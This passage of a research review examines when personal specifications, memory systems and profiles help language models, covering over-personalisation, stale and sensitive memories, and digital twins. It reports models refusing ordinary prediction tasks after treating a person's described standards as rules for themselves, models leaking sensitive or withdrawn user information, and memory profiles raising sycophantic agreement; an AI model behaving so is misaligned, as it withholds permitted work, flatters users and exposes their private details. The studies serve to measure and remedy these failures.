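| Supermemory | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Zep | 1.2 | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Mem0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| Letta | 1.4 | 1.8 | +0.4 |

The specification led the model to refuse with all five systems. The refusals lowered the score only for Supermemory and Base Layer, where the model had made a useful prediction from the facts. With the other three, its answers had already scored near the bottom of the scale.

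Two anchors seem to have caused the refusals. According to one, Keckley trusts what people witness in private life more than official accounts. According to the other, she regards legal records and verifiable evidence as proof of a person's worth. Both describe Keckley, but the model treated them as rules for its own work and replied that it should not fabricate an inner motive that her documented account did not support.

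The anchor about evidence helps a model predict Keckley if the model treats it as a description of her. She will probably produce a letter, for example, if someone doubts her word. But if the model treats the anchor as an instruction to itself, it needs a document before it may say anything about her, so it cannot make predictions about unrecorded events.

The specification encourages this confusion because its prediction entries mix descriptions of the person with directives to the model, such as the advice not to hurry towards a resolution when Augustine confesses. The prompt may add to it by asking for an answer in the person's own voice, since a model speaking as Keckley has some reason to adopt her standards of evidence.

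Gulaya defends the refusal as faithful to Keckley, who also declined to explain herself when she spoke to the Garlands. But her memoir tells readers the explanation: her mother lay in a public burial ground, in a grave so poorly marked that it would have been hard to find. Even if Keckley had told nobody, the accurate prediction would have been that she kept silent, and a model that declines to predict has not predicted that.

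Gulaya audited 81 refusals that specifications had induced and classed 75 as routine caution where evidence was thin, with no question of dignity involved. One was about Ebers's disposition, which he describes as naturally cheerful. With facts from Zep, the model described him as notably positive and scored 3.40. With the specification, it produced a request for source passages instead of a prediction and scored 2.20. These refusals are exceptions, since the right specification made the model decline less often across the whole study.

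Further evidence can sometimes overcome a refusal. One question was what Hamerton would do about his trouble following spoken French. He resolved to relearn the language from the beginning. With the facts and the specification, the model refused to predict from "absent evidence" and scored 2.2. With half of the book and no specification, it found no such episode and scored 1.4. With both the book and the specification, it scored 4.2. It reasoned from an earlier episode in which Hamerton falsely claimed that he could swim, was humiliated, and resolved to become an expert swimmer.

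The specification supplied a general pattern and the book supplied a precedent for it. However, the specification alone scored 3.6, and adding the facts lowered that score, even though the answer without the facts also began with a warning about missing knowledge. When the model already had the book's raw text, adding the specification raised only 2.4% of questions by two or more steps on the scale.

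### How much selective use could gain

The 57 large gains in the Supermemory test averaged 1.55 points, and the 53 large losses averaged 1.38. Suppose a selector attached the specification to those 57 questions and to no others. Compared with using Supermemory's facts alone, the average gain per question would be

57 × 1.55 / 546 ≈ 0.16.

Attaching the specification to every question loses 0.05, so this selector would finish about 0.21 ahead of that policy. (These results follow from the counts and averages that Gulaya prints.)

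A real selector would make mistakes. The large losses come to 53 × 1.38 / 546, or about 0.13 per question. For the overall change to be −0.05, the other 436 questions must together contribute about −0.08. Let *h* be the share of large gains to which the selector attaches the specification, *f* the share of large losses, and *g* the share of the remaining questions. If it chooses at random within each group, then

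change per question ≈ 0.16*h* − 0.13*f* − 0.08*g*.

A selector that attached the specification to 70% of the questions with large gains, 30% of those with large losses and 30% of the rest would gain about 0.05 of a point, less than a third of what perfect selection would gain.

The large gains offer at most 0.16, because that figure relies on knowing the scores. The 57 gains would probably shrink on a second run because of regression to the mean. The calculation leaves out gains of less than a point, which perfect selection could also collect, but disagreement among the judges makes these even harder to distinguish from noise.

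Noise alone could produce a similar split. If the specification had no effect and the score differences were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.78, about 55 of the 546 scores would rise by a point or more and about 55 would fall by as much. These changes would average about 1.4 points in each direction. The observed figures are fairly close to these. However, this explanation requires a lot of noise, and the contents of the answers suggest that some changes had real causes. Repeating both conditions several times for every question would show which gains and losses persist.

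Some of the changes may also come from technical failures. In the Supermemory data, 30 responses were failure notices instead of predictions, 28 for Equiano and two for Augustine, and the judges scored them all 1. Gulaya says leaving them out would slightly raise the specification's average effect. This suggests that they count mainly as losses, which sorting the questions differently could not have prevented.

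### From examples to a rule

Before scoring, Gulaya registered the hypothesis that a specification's effect on retrieved facts depends on the type of question. An appendix lists three patterns under that hypothesis, but he named them after seeing the answers. He has not counted how often each pattern occurs or said which features of a question lead to it. Unless someone labels the questions in advance, the patterns can fit any result, because a higher score can be taken to mean that the question needed interpretation and a lower score that the facts were enough.

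Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the study's one set of labels after the questions had been written. It classed 60 of the 546 questions as literal recall, 366 as interpretive inference and 120 as likely to trigger a refusal. Compared with no context, the specification alone raised scores by 0.79 on the recall questions, 0.40 on the interpretive ones and 0.42 on those likely to trigger a refusal. The largest gain was on recall questions, although the paper's abstract places it on questions that require interpretation.

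Gulaya attributes the larger gain on recall questions mainly to their low starting point, since two-thirds of them had baselines of 1.5 or less. However, among the nine low-baseline people, recall questions still gained more than interpretive ones (1.12 against 0.67). He argues that the specification's distinctive contribution is to interpretive questions, where retrieved facts help only up to a point. Comparing the specification with no context cannot test this claim, because the claim is about what the specification adds beyond facts.

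A proper test would first label each question using only its text and the retrieved facts. Researchers could use half of the people to set a rule for which labels call for a specification, then test the rule on the other half. The rule would have to beat both always attaching the specification and never attaching it. Gulaya proposes serving specifications selectively as future work and is developing a server that selects which parts of a specification to send.

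Research on a related problem suggests that a selector may need information about the person as well as the question. *Beyond Task-Only Matching* (2026) examines how an AI agent chooses among its skills when the right choice depends on the user. Matching skills to the task alone ranked the right skill first for 42.6% of these requests, while methods that also used the user's profile reached 63.0%. The paper covers only the choice between skills, so it does not show when a specification would be better than a list of facts.

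Another approach is to let the model decide as it works. In *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), a model receives a question together with the user's past questions. It must plan first, and can then choose among actions that include reasoning, personalising, clarifying and answering, and can revise its answer afterwards. An assistant could similarly consult its specification when the facts fall short. But it would have to detect that they had fallen short, and the model that predicted Cortés would accept help showed no sign of doing so.

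### Signs to look for and wording to try

A rough way to sort questions, until someone tests a better one, is to have the model draft an answer from the facts and use the form of that draft to decide whether to add the specification. This is an inference from a handful of cases, most of which Gulaya chose as illustrations.

| Sign in the draft or the question | Example | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
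| The draft admits that the facts do not settle what the person would do | Fukuzawa's visits | Add the specification |
| The draft would suit almost anyone | Ebers's patience, Cortés accepting help | Add the specification |
| The draft answers directly from particular facts about the person | Yung Wing's explanations | Leave it out |
| The question asks for a private reason that the record does not contain | Keckley and the grave | Ask the person, or request a prediction marked as uncertain |

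A generic draft is the hardest sign to recognise because it can sound confident. Replacing the person's name with a general description, as in the baseline test, also helps to detect one. If the answer stays the same, the facts probably had little effect on it. This takes an extra request to the model, which may be worthwhile for a letter sent in someone's name but not for a casual suggestion.

When the specification is included, a short instruction may reduce over-theorising: "Answer in one or two plain sentences. Use the specification only where the facts leave the answer open, and do not name its patterns." For Yung Wing, it would probably have led the model towards the practical explanation rather than an account of his role as mediator.

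To prevent refusals, the prompt needs to separate the person's standards from the model's: "This document describes how Keckley reasons. It does not set rules for your answer. Predict what she would do, in the third person, and say how confident you are." Narrower entries can also help, because "Keckley points to documents when others doubt her account" is harder to mistake for an instruction than a general principle about the moral importance of evidence.

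Removing a single sentence that causes refusals may not be enough to stop them. In 16 cases where the specification had helped greatly, Gulaya replaced the sentence that seemed most responsible for the improvement with neutral text, and the average score fell by only 0.05 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 0.35). He suggests that other parts of the specification repeat the same patterns. If so, a norm that causes refusals may also appear in several places, and a general instruction at the top would cover them all.

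Such an instruction should still let the model reject a false premise. Otherwise it would push the model to describe how Zitkala-Ša faced an execution that never happened.

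## Recognising requests whose answer should not depend on the person

People mostly ask assistants about things other than themselves. They want a paragraph translated, a program fixed or a table booked, and the assistant must decide whether its information about them is relevant to the reply. A simple test is whether a good answer would change if someone else had sent the same request. If it would not, the specification and the rest of the user's record should stay out of the prompt.

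Suppose a user asks how many grams there are in eight ounces. The answer is 227, whoever asks. The user's record may show that they bake bread every weekend, but mentioning this would not improve the answer. The answer would change if they meant fluid ounces, but which unit they mean depends on the recipe.

By contrast, a good answer to a request for somewhere to have dinner on Friday depends on the user's city, budget and diet, and perhaps on whether they enjoy noisy places. A few facts will rule out most restaurants, though a specification may help to choose between two suitable ones.

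Suppose the user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Most adults can, at the dose on the packet. Someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin should avoid it unless a doctor or pharmacist approves, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The answer depends on which medicines the user takes, so a description of how they weigh risks doesn't help. If the assistant has no list of their medicines, it should ask what they take.

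The test therefore shows which information about the person matters, as well as whether any does. It concerns what a good answer would contain, which may differ from what a model produces, because models often change their answers to suit the user without good reason.

### Memories that have nothing to do with the question

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often stored memories intrude in this way. They took long conversations from the existing LoCoMo dataset, treated one speaker in each as an assistant's user, and had language models write 1,700 questions for 20 such users. Two people checked every question.

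Of these questions, 318 have no connection with the user's interests. In one, a keen cook asks the assistant to explain the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. Another 100 are bait, which touch on something the user likes but do not depend on it, as with the baker's ounces. A further 400 are worded to lead the model to accept a false fact, a one-sided moral claim or a memory that the user never shared. The remaining 882 test whether a model gives much the same answer to different questions about one interest.

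The study covered six models, each tested without memory and with each of four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 means no over-personalisation. The last column comes from LoCoMo's own test of whether a system can recall what the user said.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait | False facts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
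| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 81.0 | n/a |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |

Models without memory were bound to get near-perfect scores, since they cannot bring up a hobby they have no record of. The scores for false facts are more informative, because a model without memory can fail there too. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims roughly halved once it had memories of the user.

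MEMOS had the best recall and some of the worst intrusions, which suggests that high recall and intrusions tend to occur together. Mem0 does not fit this pattern, because its intrusions were almost as bad but its recall was very low. Its recall score is so low that the set-up may have been faulty.

Hu and colleagues trace the intrusions to two causes. The memory systems returned something even when nothing they stored was relevant, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Stricter matching would help in the HTTP case but not in the bait cases, because the memories in the bait cases closely resemble the question.

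The researchers tried five remedies that act after retrieval. Three prompt the model to check whether each memory is relevant, and two condense the memories before the model answers. The remedies with the largest effects improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20.0%, but often lowered recall, by as much as 8.5%. Two others, a self-criticism prompt and a condensing method called ComoRAG, left recall roughly unchanged but improved the score by at most 6.7%. No remedy brought the score close to its level without memory.

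### Memories to ignore, to consider and to obey

An assistant that can only use a memory or leave it out will handle some requests badly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to treat a preference. The assistant should ignore it when it is irrelevant to the request, consider it when both tailored and general suggestions would be welcome, and obey it when ignoring it would make the answer wrong. For example, if a user who likes strong rhythms asks for music to fall asleep to, the assistant should ignore that taste, even though a search for memories about music will find it. If a vegetarian asks for a recipe, the assistant should obey the dietary preference.

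The researchers generated 8,255 pairs of preferences and requests, and used a test set of 953 that people had checked. People asked to classify single preferences recognised 86% of those that should be ignored. Four models recognised between 6% and 38%, even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied.

They also had the models write replies, which GPT-4.1 judged. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies that treated the preference correctly, first with an ordinary prompt and then with RP-Reasoner, the remedy they devised.

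| Model | Preference to ignore | Preference to consider | Preference to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 → 78 | 94 → 78 | 60 → 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 → 72 | 100 → 94 | 96 → 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 → 70 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-5 | 7 → 72 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

With the ordinary prompt, the three larger models used almost every preference they received, so they did very well when the preference mattered and very poorly when it did not. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The models' written replies fit this conclusion, but in the classification test the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. Four models are too few to establish whether the conclusion is right.

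Simple prompts did little to help. When reminded that some preferences might not apply, the three larger models still scored 8% or below on preferences they should have ignored. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the user's preferences lowered all four models' scores to 2% or less, perhaps because the prompt also asked for a personalised answer at the end.

RP-Reasoner works by asking why the user would have phrased the request as they did. For each possible intention *i*, it considers the request *q* and the memory *m*:

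P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*).

The first term on the right is how likely the user is to write this request if they have that intention. The second is how plausible the intention is for this user before they write anything. The model ranks the intentions on each term, adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the lowest total.

In one of the paper's examples, a user who loves lively parties asks for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. The user would probably have mentioned a party if they had wanted one for the cat, so the first term counts against using the preference. The ordinary approach instead made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely in the reply.

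The larger models made these gains with little loss of useful personalisation, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 16 points lower on preferences it should have considered. The method also needs about twice as much computation as step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt contained several preferences, the method handled all of them correctly in only 19% to 26% of cases, compared with 1% to 8% for the ordinary prompt.

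Feng and colleagues also tested the methods on failures collected from a commercial assistant. RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73.4% of these cases, and the ordinary prompt did so in 48.2%. Reminding the model to use personal information sensibly is a poor safeguard, since the prompt with that reminder did so in only 12.6%.

It may work better to decide whether a request needs personal information before adding any to the prompt. A model could read the request alone and list the kinds of fact that would change a good answer. For the question about ounces it would list none, and for the one about ibuprofen it would list medicines and medical conditions, which the assistant could then look up. This follows from the results above, but none of these researchers tested it.

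### Information that is stale, sensitive or withdrawn

A relevant memory can still be the wrong one to use. The user may have moved on from an interest, may not want an illness mentioned, or may have told the assistant to forget something. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with newer models.

The researchers started with more than a million records of what people liked, saved or skipped on social media. The dataset combined records from similar people, so none of the 200 resulting users is a real individual. GPT-5.5 then wrote each user a personality, posts, messages and chatbot conversations, and they added sensitive events such as a divorce or surgery.

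The models either read a user's full history of about 400,000 tokens, read a short summary they had written themselves, received facts retrieved by Mem0, or searched the files as agents. The table gives the worst and best scores, out of 100, among the eight combinations of model and method.

| Information the assistant should leave out | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 74.9 (GPT-5.5, Mem0) | 87.3 (Claude Opus 4.8, search) |
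| Already used several times | 80.5 (Claude Opus 4.8, search) | 98.2 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary) |
| Stale | 56.9 (GPT-5.5, Mem0) | 79.7 (GPT-5.5, summary) |
| Sensitive | 38.0 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history) | 77.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, search) |
| Withdrawn by the user, or awkward to mention | 59.7 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history) | 83.4 (Claude Opus 4.8, search) |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at leaving out irrelevant and withdrawn information but the worst at avoiding repetition, so a model that does well on one kind of restraint may do poorly on another.

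Mem0 had the most trouble with stale information. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired preference in 51.4% of cases when given Mem0's facts, compared with 25.7% when it used its own summary. The expired preferences included shipping a car and planning a cruise. A retrieved fact about a cruise remains on topic after the cruise ends, and its wording does not show that the trip is over. A specification has the same weakness if it turns a temporary concern into a general pattern, so its entries need dates or conditions under which they lapse.

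The summaries helped one model and harmed another. Across three tests of restraint (irrelevant, sensitive and withdrawn information), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0 with the full history and 69.9 with a summary. The share of its answers that leaked sensitive information fell from 36.6% to 6.5%. GPT-5.5's score fell from 75.4 to 71.0. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treated anything in a tidy profile as safe to use.

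The researchers swapped the two models' summaries to find out whether the summary or the model using it was responsible for the difference in restraint. GPT-5.5 became less restrained with Gemini's summary, while Gemini became more restrained with GPT-5.5's. Gemini's summaries were evidently not safer. The two models treat a summary differently, so restraint, like the baseline, needs to be tested separately on each model.

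The summaries improved ordinary personalised answers, raising GPT-5.5's score from 46.6 to 57.7 and Gemini's from 45.3 to 52.5. But they discarded details, and scores for finding an old post from a vague description fell from 48.8 to 6.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 39.4 to 25.9 for Gemini.

When another experiment removed the sensitive events from the full history, restraint rose by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Leaving out a divorce is a sensible default, but leaving out the warfarin, which is also sensitive, would be dangerous. An assistant could store sensitive facts separately from the specification and look them up only when a request depends on them.

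### Whether a profile improves the answer at all

These benchmarks consist largely of situations designed to expose misuse. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined more broadly whether giving an assistant a profile of the person improves its answers to people's actual requests, and found that the answers got slightly worse on average.

The study uses 1,000 requests to a large Chinese AI assistant from users who had agreed to share their conversations. They come from sessions in which the user had given negative feedback, so they are harder to satisfy than usual. The requests cover 12 kinds of task, from office writing to companionship.

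Each request comes with a profile of seven labels: how the user tends to rate answers, age group, price range of their device, how heavily they use AI, stage of life, type of region and level of education. One describes a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who uses AI heavily and tends to be critical. These profiles are largely demographic, so a behavioural specification might do better or worse.

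Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered every request with and without the profile. The prompts were otherwise identical. A judge then compared the two responses in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one it read first.

The judge was a model trained on cases in which users had asked for a second answer. On 800 pairs of responses for which the user's real choice was known, it picked that choice 76.9% of the time without the profile and 81.9% with it, close to the 82.7% average of ten human annotators. Most of this improvement concerned style, and the profile did not help the judge recognise what the user needed.

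When the judge could not see the profile, it preferred the profile-free response in 62.5% of comparisons. Such a judge may not recognise why a response was tailored, for example when an assistant simplifies an explanation for an older user. But when the judge saw the true profile, it still preferred the profile-free response in 54.8% of comparisons.

#### What the scrambled profile shows

Hong and colleagues also gave the judge a scrambled profile instead of the true one, much as Gulaya used another person's specification as a control. This removed 57% of the drop from 62.5% to 54.8% in how often the judge preferred the profile-free response, which implies a rate of about 59.2% with the scrambled profile.

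More than half of the shift depended on the profile being right, but 43% remained when the details were wrong. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that the match between user and profile explains the difference and that the mere presence of a profile does not. However, a scrambled profile will often be partly right by chance, because each label has only a few possible values.

#### Who gained and on what

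The average combines groups of users with very different results. When the judge was informed, the tailored response won 62.8% of comparisons for people who rate answers often and 61.3% for those who tend to be critical, but only 39.5% for people who never rate answers and 38.1% for those who rarely do. These last two groups make up 65.6% of the users, so the average mostly reflects their results. If each group counted equally, the two responses would win about equally often.

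Differences between subjects were smaller. Tailored responses did best on current affairs, where they reached only about an even split (50.9%), followed by travel (49.1%) and everyday services (48.5%). They did worst on law (37.8%), shopping (37.9%) and computing (39.1%).

The simple test predicts some of this, since a compiler error has the same cause for everyone and a good holiday depends on who is going. The shopping result is surprising because what to buy also depends on the person. The profile may have had the wrong information, as a shopping request can depend on facts that an age group and a type of region do not reveal, such as the person's shoe size or what they already own.

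#### Shorter answers

Six of the seven assistants systematically shortened their responses when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened them, the less the judge preferred its tailored versions, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.5 did not systematically shorten its responses, and it was the only assistant whose tailored versions won in every group of users, with 57.1% to 72.0% of comparisons. It ranked only sixth for overall answer quality, so its success with profiles did not come from being the strongest model.

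A correlation across seven assistants cannot prove that shortening caused the losses. The judge may also favour long answers, although excessive length was one of the most common faults in the original conversations. A likely explanation is that the profile led the assistants to simplify their answers and cut material that the user needed. If so, instructing them to keep the full content and adapt only the parts the profile is relevant to might prevent some of the losses.

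#### When the conversation has already revealed the user

Profiles did best at the start of a conversation. With no earlier messages, the tailored response won 50.2% of comparisons. After one earlier turn it won 42.7%, after two or three turns 41.5%, and after four or more 39.6%. The pattern held across groups of users.

Later in a conversation, the user's own messages have shown what they want, how much they understand and how they like to be answered. The profile repeats some of this more vaguely and may contradict the rest. If a profile indicates little schooling but the user has just asked a detailed question about contract law, the question is the better guide to how much they understand.

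Even at the start of a conversation, answers with the profile were on average no better or worse than answers without it. This finding supports using a profile sparingly at the start and dropping it as the conversation goes on.

### Agreeing with the user

When a user describes a quarrel and asks whether they were wrong, the answer should depend on what happened, so two people who behaved the same way should get the same verdict. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that personal context makes several models more likely to take the user's side, a kind of excessive agreement usually called sycophancy.

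In one study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then answered ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

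Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile made from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
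| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile did more harm than the full conversations it came from. Unlike the conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Length also had an effect, as conversations unrelated to the user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

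GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, showed no significant change, so the problem is avoidable. All five models are now old, and later ones may behave differently.

The researchers also had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Personal context made no difference on average. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards the student's views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

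In this case, a more accurate description does more harm. A specification that correctly identifies someone's convictions lets a model tell them what they already think. The specification is useful for predicting how they will vote, but it should be left out of the prompt when they ask for an explanation of a tax proposal.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

A role prompt such as "You are an expert mathematician" assigns the model a role, whereas a specification describes someone other than the model. The two are easy to confuse because both put a description of a person at the top of the prompt, so people cite some evidence about role prompts against personalisation in general.

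*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 roles on six fairly small models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert.

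The roles helped with some other work. On a test that scores written answers out of ten, they raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered scores for coding by the same amount. A "safety monitor" role increased the share of harmful requests that one model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The researchers suggest that a role strengthens habits of style and obedience, which models learn late in training, and interferes with recalling facts they learned earlier.

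The loss varies widely between models. Matched expert roles lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by only 1.4 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.4% to 46.3%. Llama's social science score fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. This suggests that the role disrupted how Llama gave its answers, in addition to any effect on its knowledge. Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to today's leading systems.

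As a remedy, the researchers trained a small addition to each model that reproduces the benefits of the roles, with a switch that turns it on or off for each request. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the switch turned the addition on for about 6% of the knowledge questions and about three-quarters of the safety ones. Used selectively in this way, the addition left the model's MMLU score at 71.7% and raised its average across all tests from 71.8 to 73.5.

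None of this shows that a specification lowers factual accuracy. But a specification becomes a role prompt when the instructions tell the model to answer as the person, as they did in Gulaya's experiment. Answering as Augustine makes sense when the task is to predict what he would say about his own failures, but the model should answer a question about dice in its own voice.

### Consent and correction

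There is also an ethical reason to withhold some descriptions, even if they would improve the answer. A person may not have agreed to a description of how they think, or may be unable to see and correct it. None of these studies measured the harm this does, and a description made in secret could score well on every benchmark above.

The methods for making such descriptions can infer much that people have not disclosed. The system that built the artificial users of *PersonaMem-v3* infers hidden worries, private hobbies and medical treatments from what someone looks at and skips. These users were not real people, but a company could apply similar methods to its customers. The customers might object to a true inference as much as to a false one, because they never chose to share that information.

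Consent to one use of personal information does not cover every other use. People who let an assistant remember their diet have not agreed to let it build a theory of their character, still less to let an employer or insurer use that theory. Hong and colleagues obtained consent before collecting any conversations, and they warn against using their profiles for consequential decisions about individuals. A specification looks more authoritative than seven labels, so people will be more tempted to use it for such decisions.

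The record also includes people other than the user. Letters and messages contain the habits and troubles of the people who wrote back, who usually have not consented to the use of this information. Someone making a specification can leave them out unless they are essential to describing the user.

A description in ordinary language is easier to correct. Jiang and colleagues point out that users can read a text summary, find what is outdated or wrong, and edit it, which they cannot do with a model's internal representations. A prose specification has the same advantage if the person can open it. Whoever corrects it must change every place where the pattern recurs, as well as the facts from which the program would otherwise write the same claim again.

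## Choosing how much to say about the person, and in what form

When a request calls for information about the person, someone has to decide how much to give the model. A few demographic facts fit on one line and take almost no effort to collect. An account of the person's values, habits and past decisions can take hours to gather, which is worthwhile only if it helps the model predict that person better than the demographic facts do.

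Studies of digital twins are the best evidence on this, because they compare a model's answers with those living people gave to the same questions. They avoid two weaknesses of Gulaya's experiment, which relied on dead memoirists and used models as judges. But most of the twins were based on survey answers, and none received a behavioural specification like his. The studies show what kinds of personal detail help a model, but we can only infer that the same kinds would help in a specification.

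### What several hundred answers can predict

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds. Fourteen questions were demographic and 279 came from personality tests. The rest covered reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, 16 classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Two weeks after the third round opened, the researchers repeated the experiments and the pricing task in a fourth round to measure how consistently people answer. The four rounds took each person about 2.4 hours in total.

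The researchers held back the 88 repeated questions, gave GPT-4.1-mini the person's other answers, and had it answer the 88 as that person. They scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ width of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On a yes-or-no question it scores 1 or 0.

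The twins averaged 71.7%. People agreed with their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time by the same measure, so the twins reached about 88% of people's agreement with themselves. That sounds better than it is, because random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of people's agreement with themselves. Measured from guessing upwards, the twins covered about 56% of the distance to self-agreement. (The last two percentages follow from the printed averages.)

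Even with hundreds of answers about a person, the model evidently based some of its responses on its own knowledge and opinions. The twins' answers were better informed than the people's and showed more trust in medicine. Almost all the twins (98.8%) gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, and only 4% refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, compared with about 45% of the people.

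Toubia and colleagues did not test twins given only the demographic facts, so we can't tell from their result how much the other 400 or so answers contributed.

### The same people described by fourteen facts

Some of the same researchers made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions for each person, given different amounts of information about them.

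| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record is 128,000 characters long, give or take, about as long as a short book. It improved accuracy over the 14 facts by 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37).

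Correlation improved more clearly. For each outcome, it measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they are unrelated. The full record therefore helped the model tell people apart, though a correlation of 0.197 is still weak.

Peng and colleagues also measured the average difference between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A twin with the full record differed from the same person's demographic twin by 0.132 and from the person by 0.252. The researchers conclude that the model relies on demographic stereotypes even when it has much better information. However, some of the closeness between the twins is expected, because they share the same model's tendencies and lack the variation that mood and misread questions add to a person's answers.

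The records may also be part of the problem. The researchers trained a conventional prediction program on the same records and on some participants' answers to the new question, answers that the twins never received. The program's correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people, and the twins matched the correlation it reached with about 180. Decades of personality scales apparently contain only limited information about what someone will do in a new situation, whichever method is used.

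### How accuracy can stay level while correlation rises

Suppose five people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins try to predict the ratings.

| Person | Own answer | Twin from demographics | Twin from full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Farid | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grace | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Hugo | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ines | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| **Average distance from own answer** | | 1.4 | 1.4 |
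| **Accuracy** | | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 0.96 |

The demographic twins give nearly everyone a 4, which is never very wrong for people scattered around 4. The twins with the full record put people in almost the right order but rate all of them too high. The two sets are equally accurate, missing by 1.4 points on average.

The detailed twins' error is easier to correct than the demographic twins'. Someone who learns from a few real answers that the detailed twins run 1.4 points high can subtract 1.4 from each twin's answer, which raises their accuracy to 0.92. The demographic twins average only 0.2 points too low, and correcting that leaves their accuracy at 0.77, because they contain no information about which people agree more than others.

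One real outcome in the study, a rating of how little control people felt they had, shows a similar pattern. With the full record, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

The choice of measure depends on the task. An assistant that replies to an invitation on Hugo's behalf needs to be right about Hugo, so its accuracy matters and should be compared with that of a model that knows nothing about him. Knowing that he is keener than Grace doesn't help if the assistant accepts an invitation he would have refused. A charity deciding which supporters to ring first needs correlation, since it only has to know who is more likely to give. A government department that wants to know average support for a policy needs the group mean to be right. The detailed twins in the example are worse for this, with a mean of 5.4 against the true mean of 4.0.

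### Two-hour interviews

The best-known evidence for rich descriptions comes from Park and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model then received each person's transcript, about 6,500 words, and answered survey questions as that person.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these interview agents reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Agents with only demographic information reached 0.74. Normalised accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. Adding survey answers to the interview raised the survey score to 0.86. The interview agents did less well on a personality test (0.80) and on games played for money (0.66).

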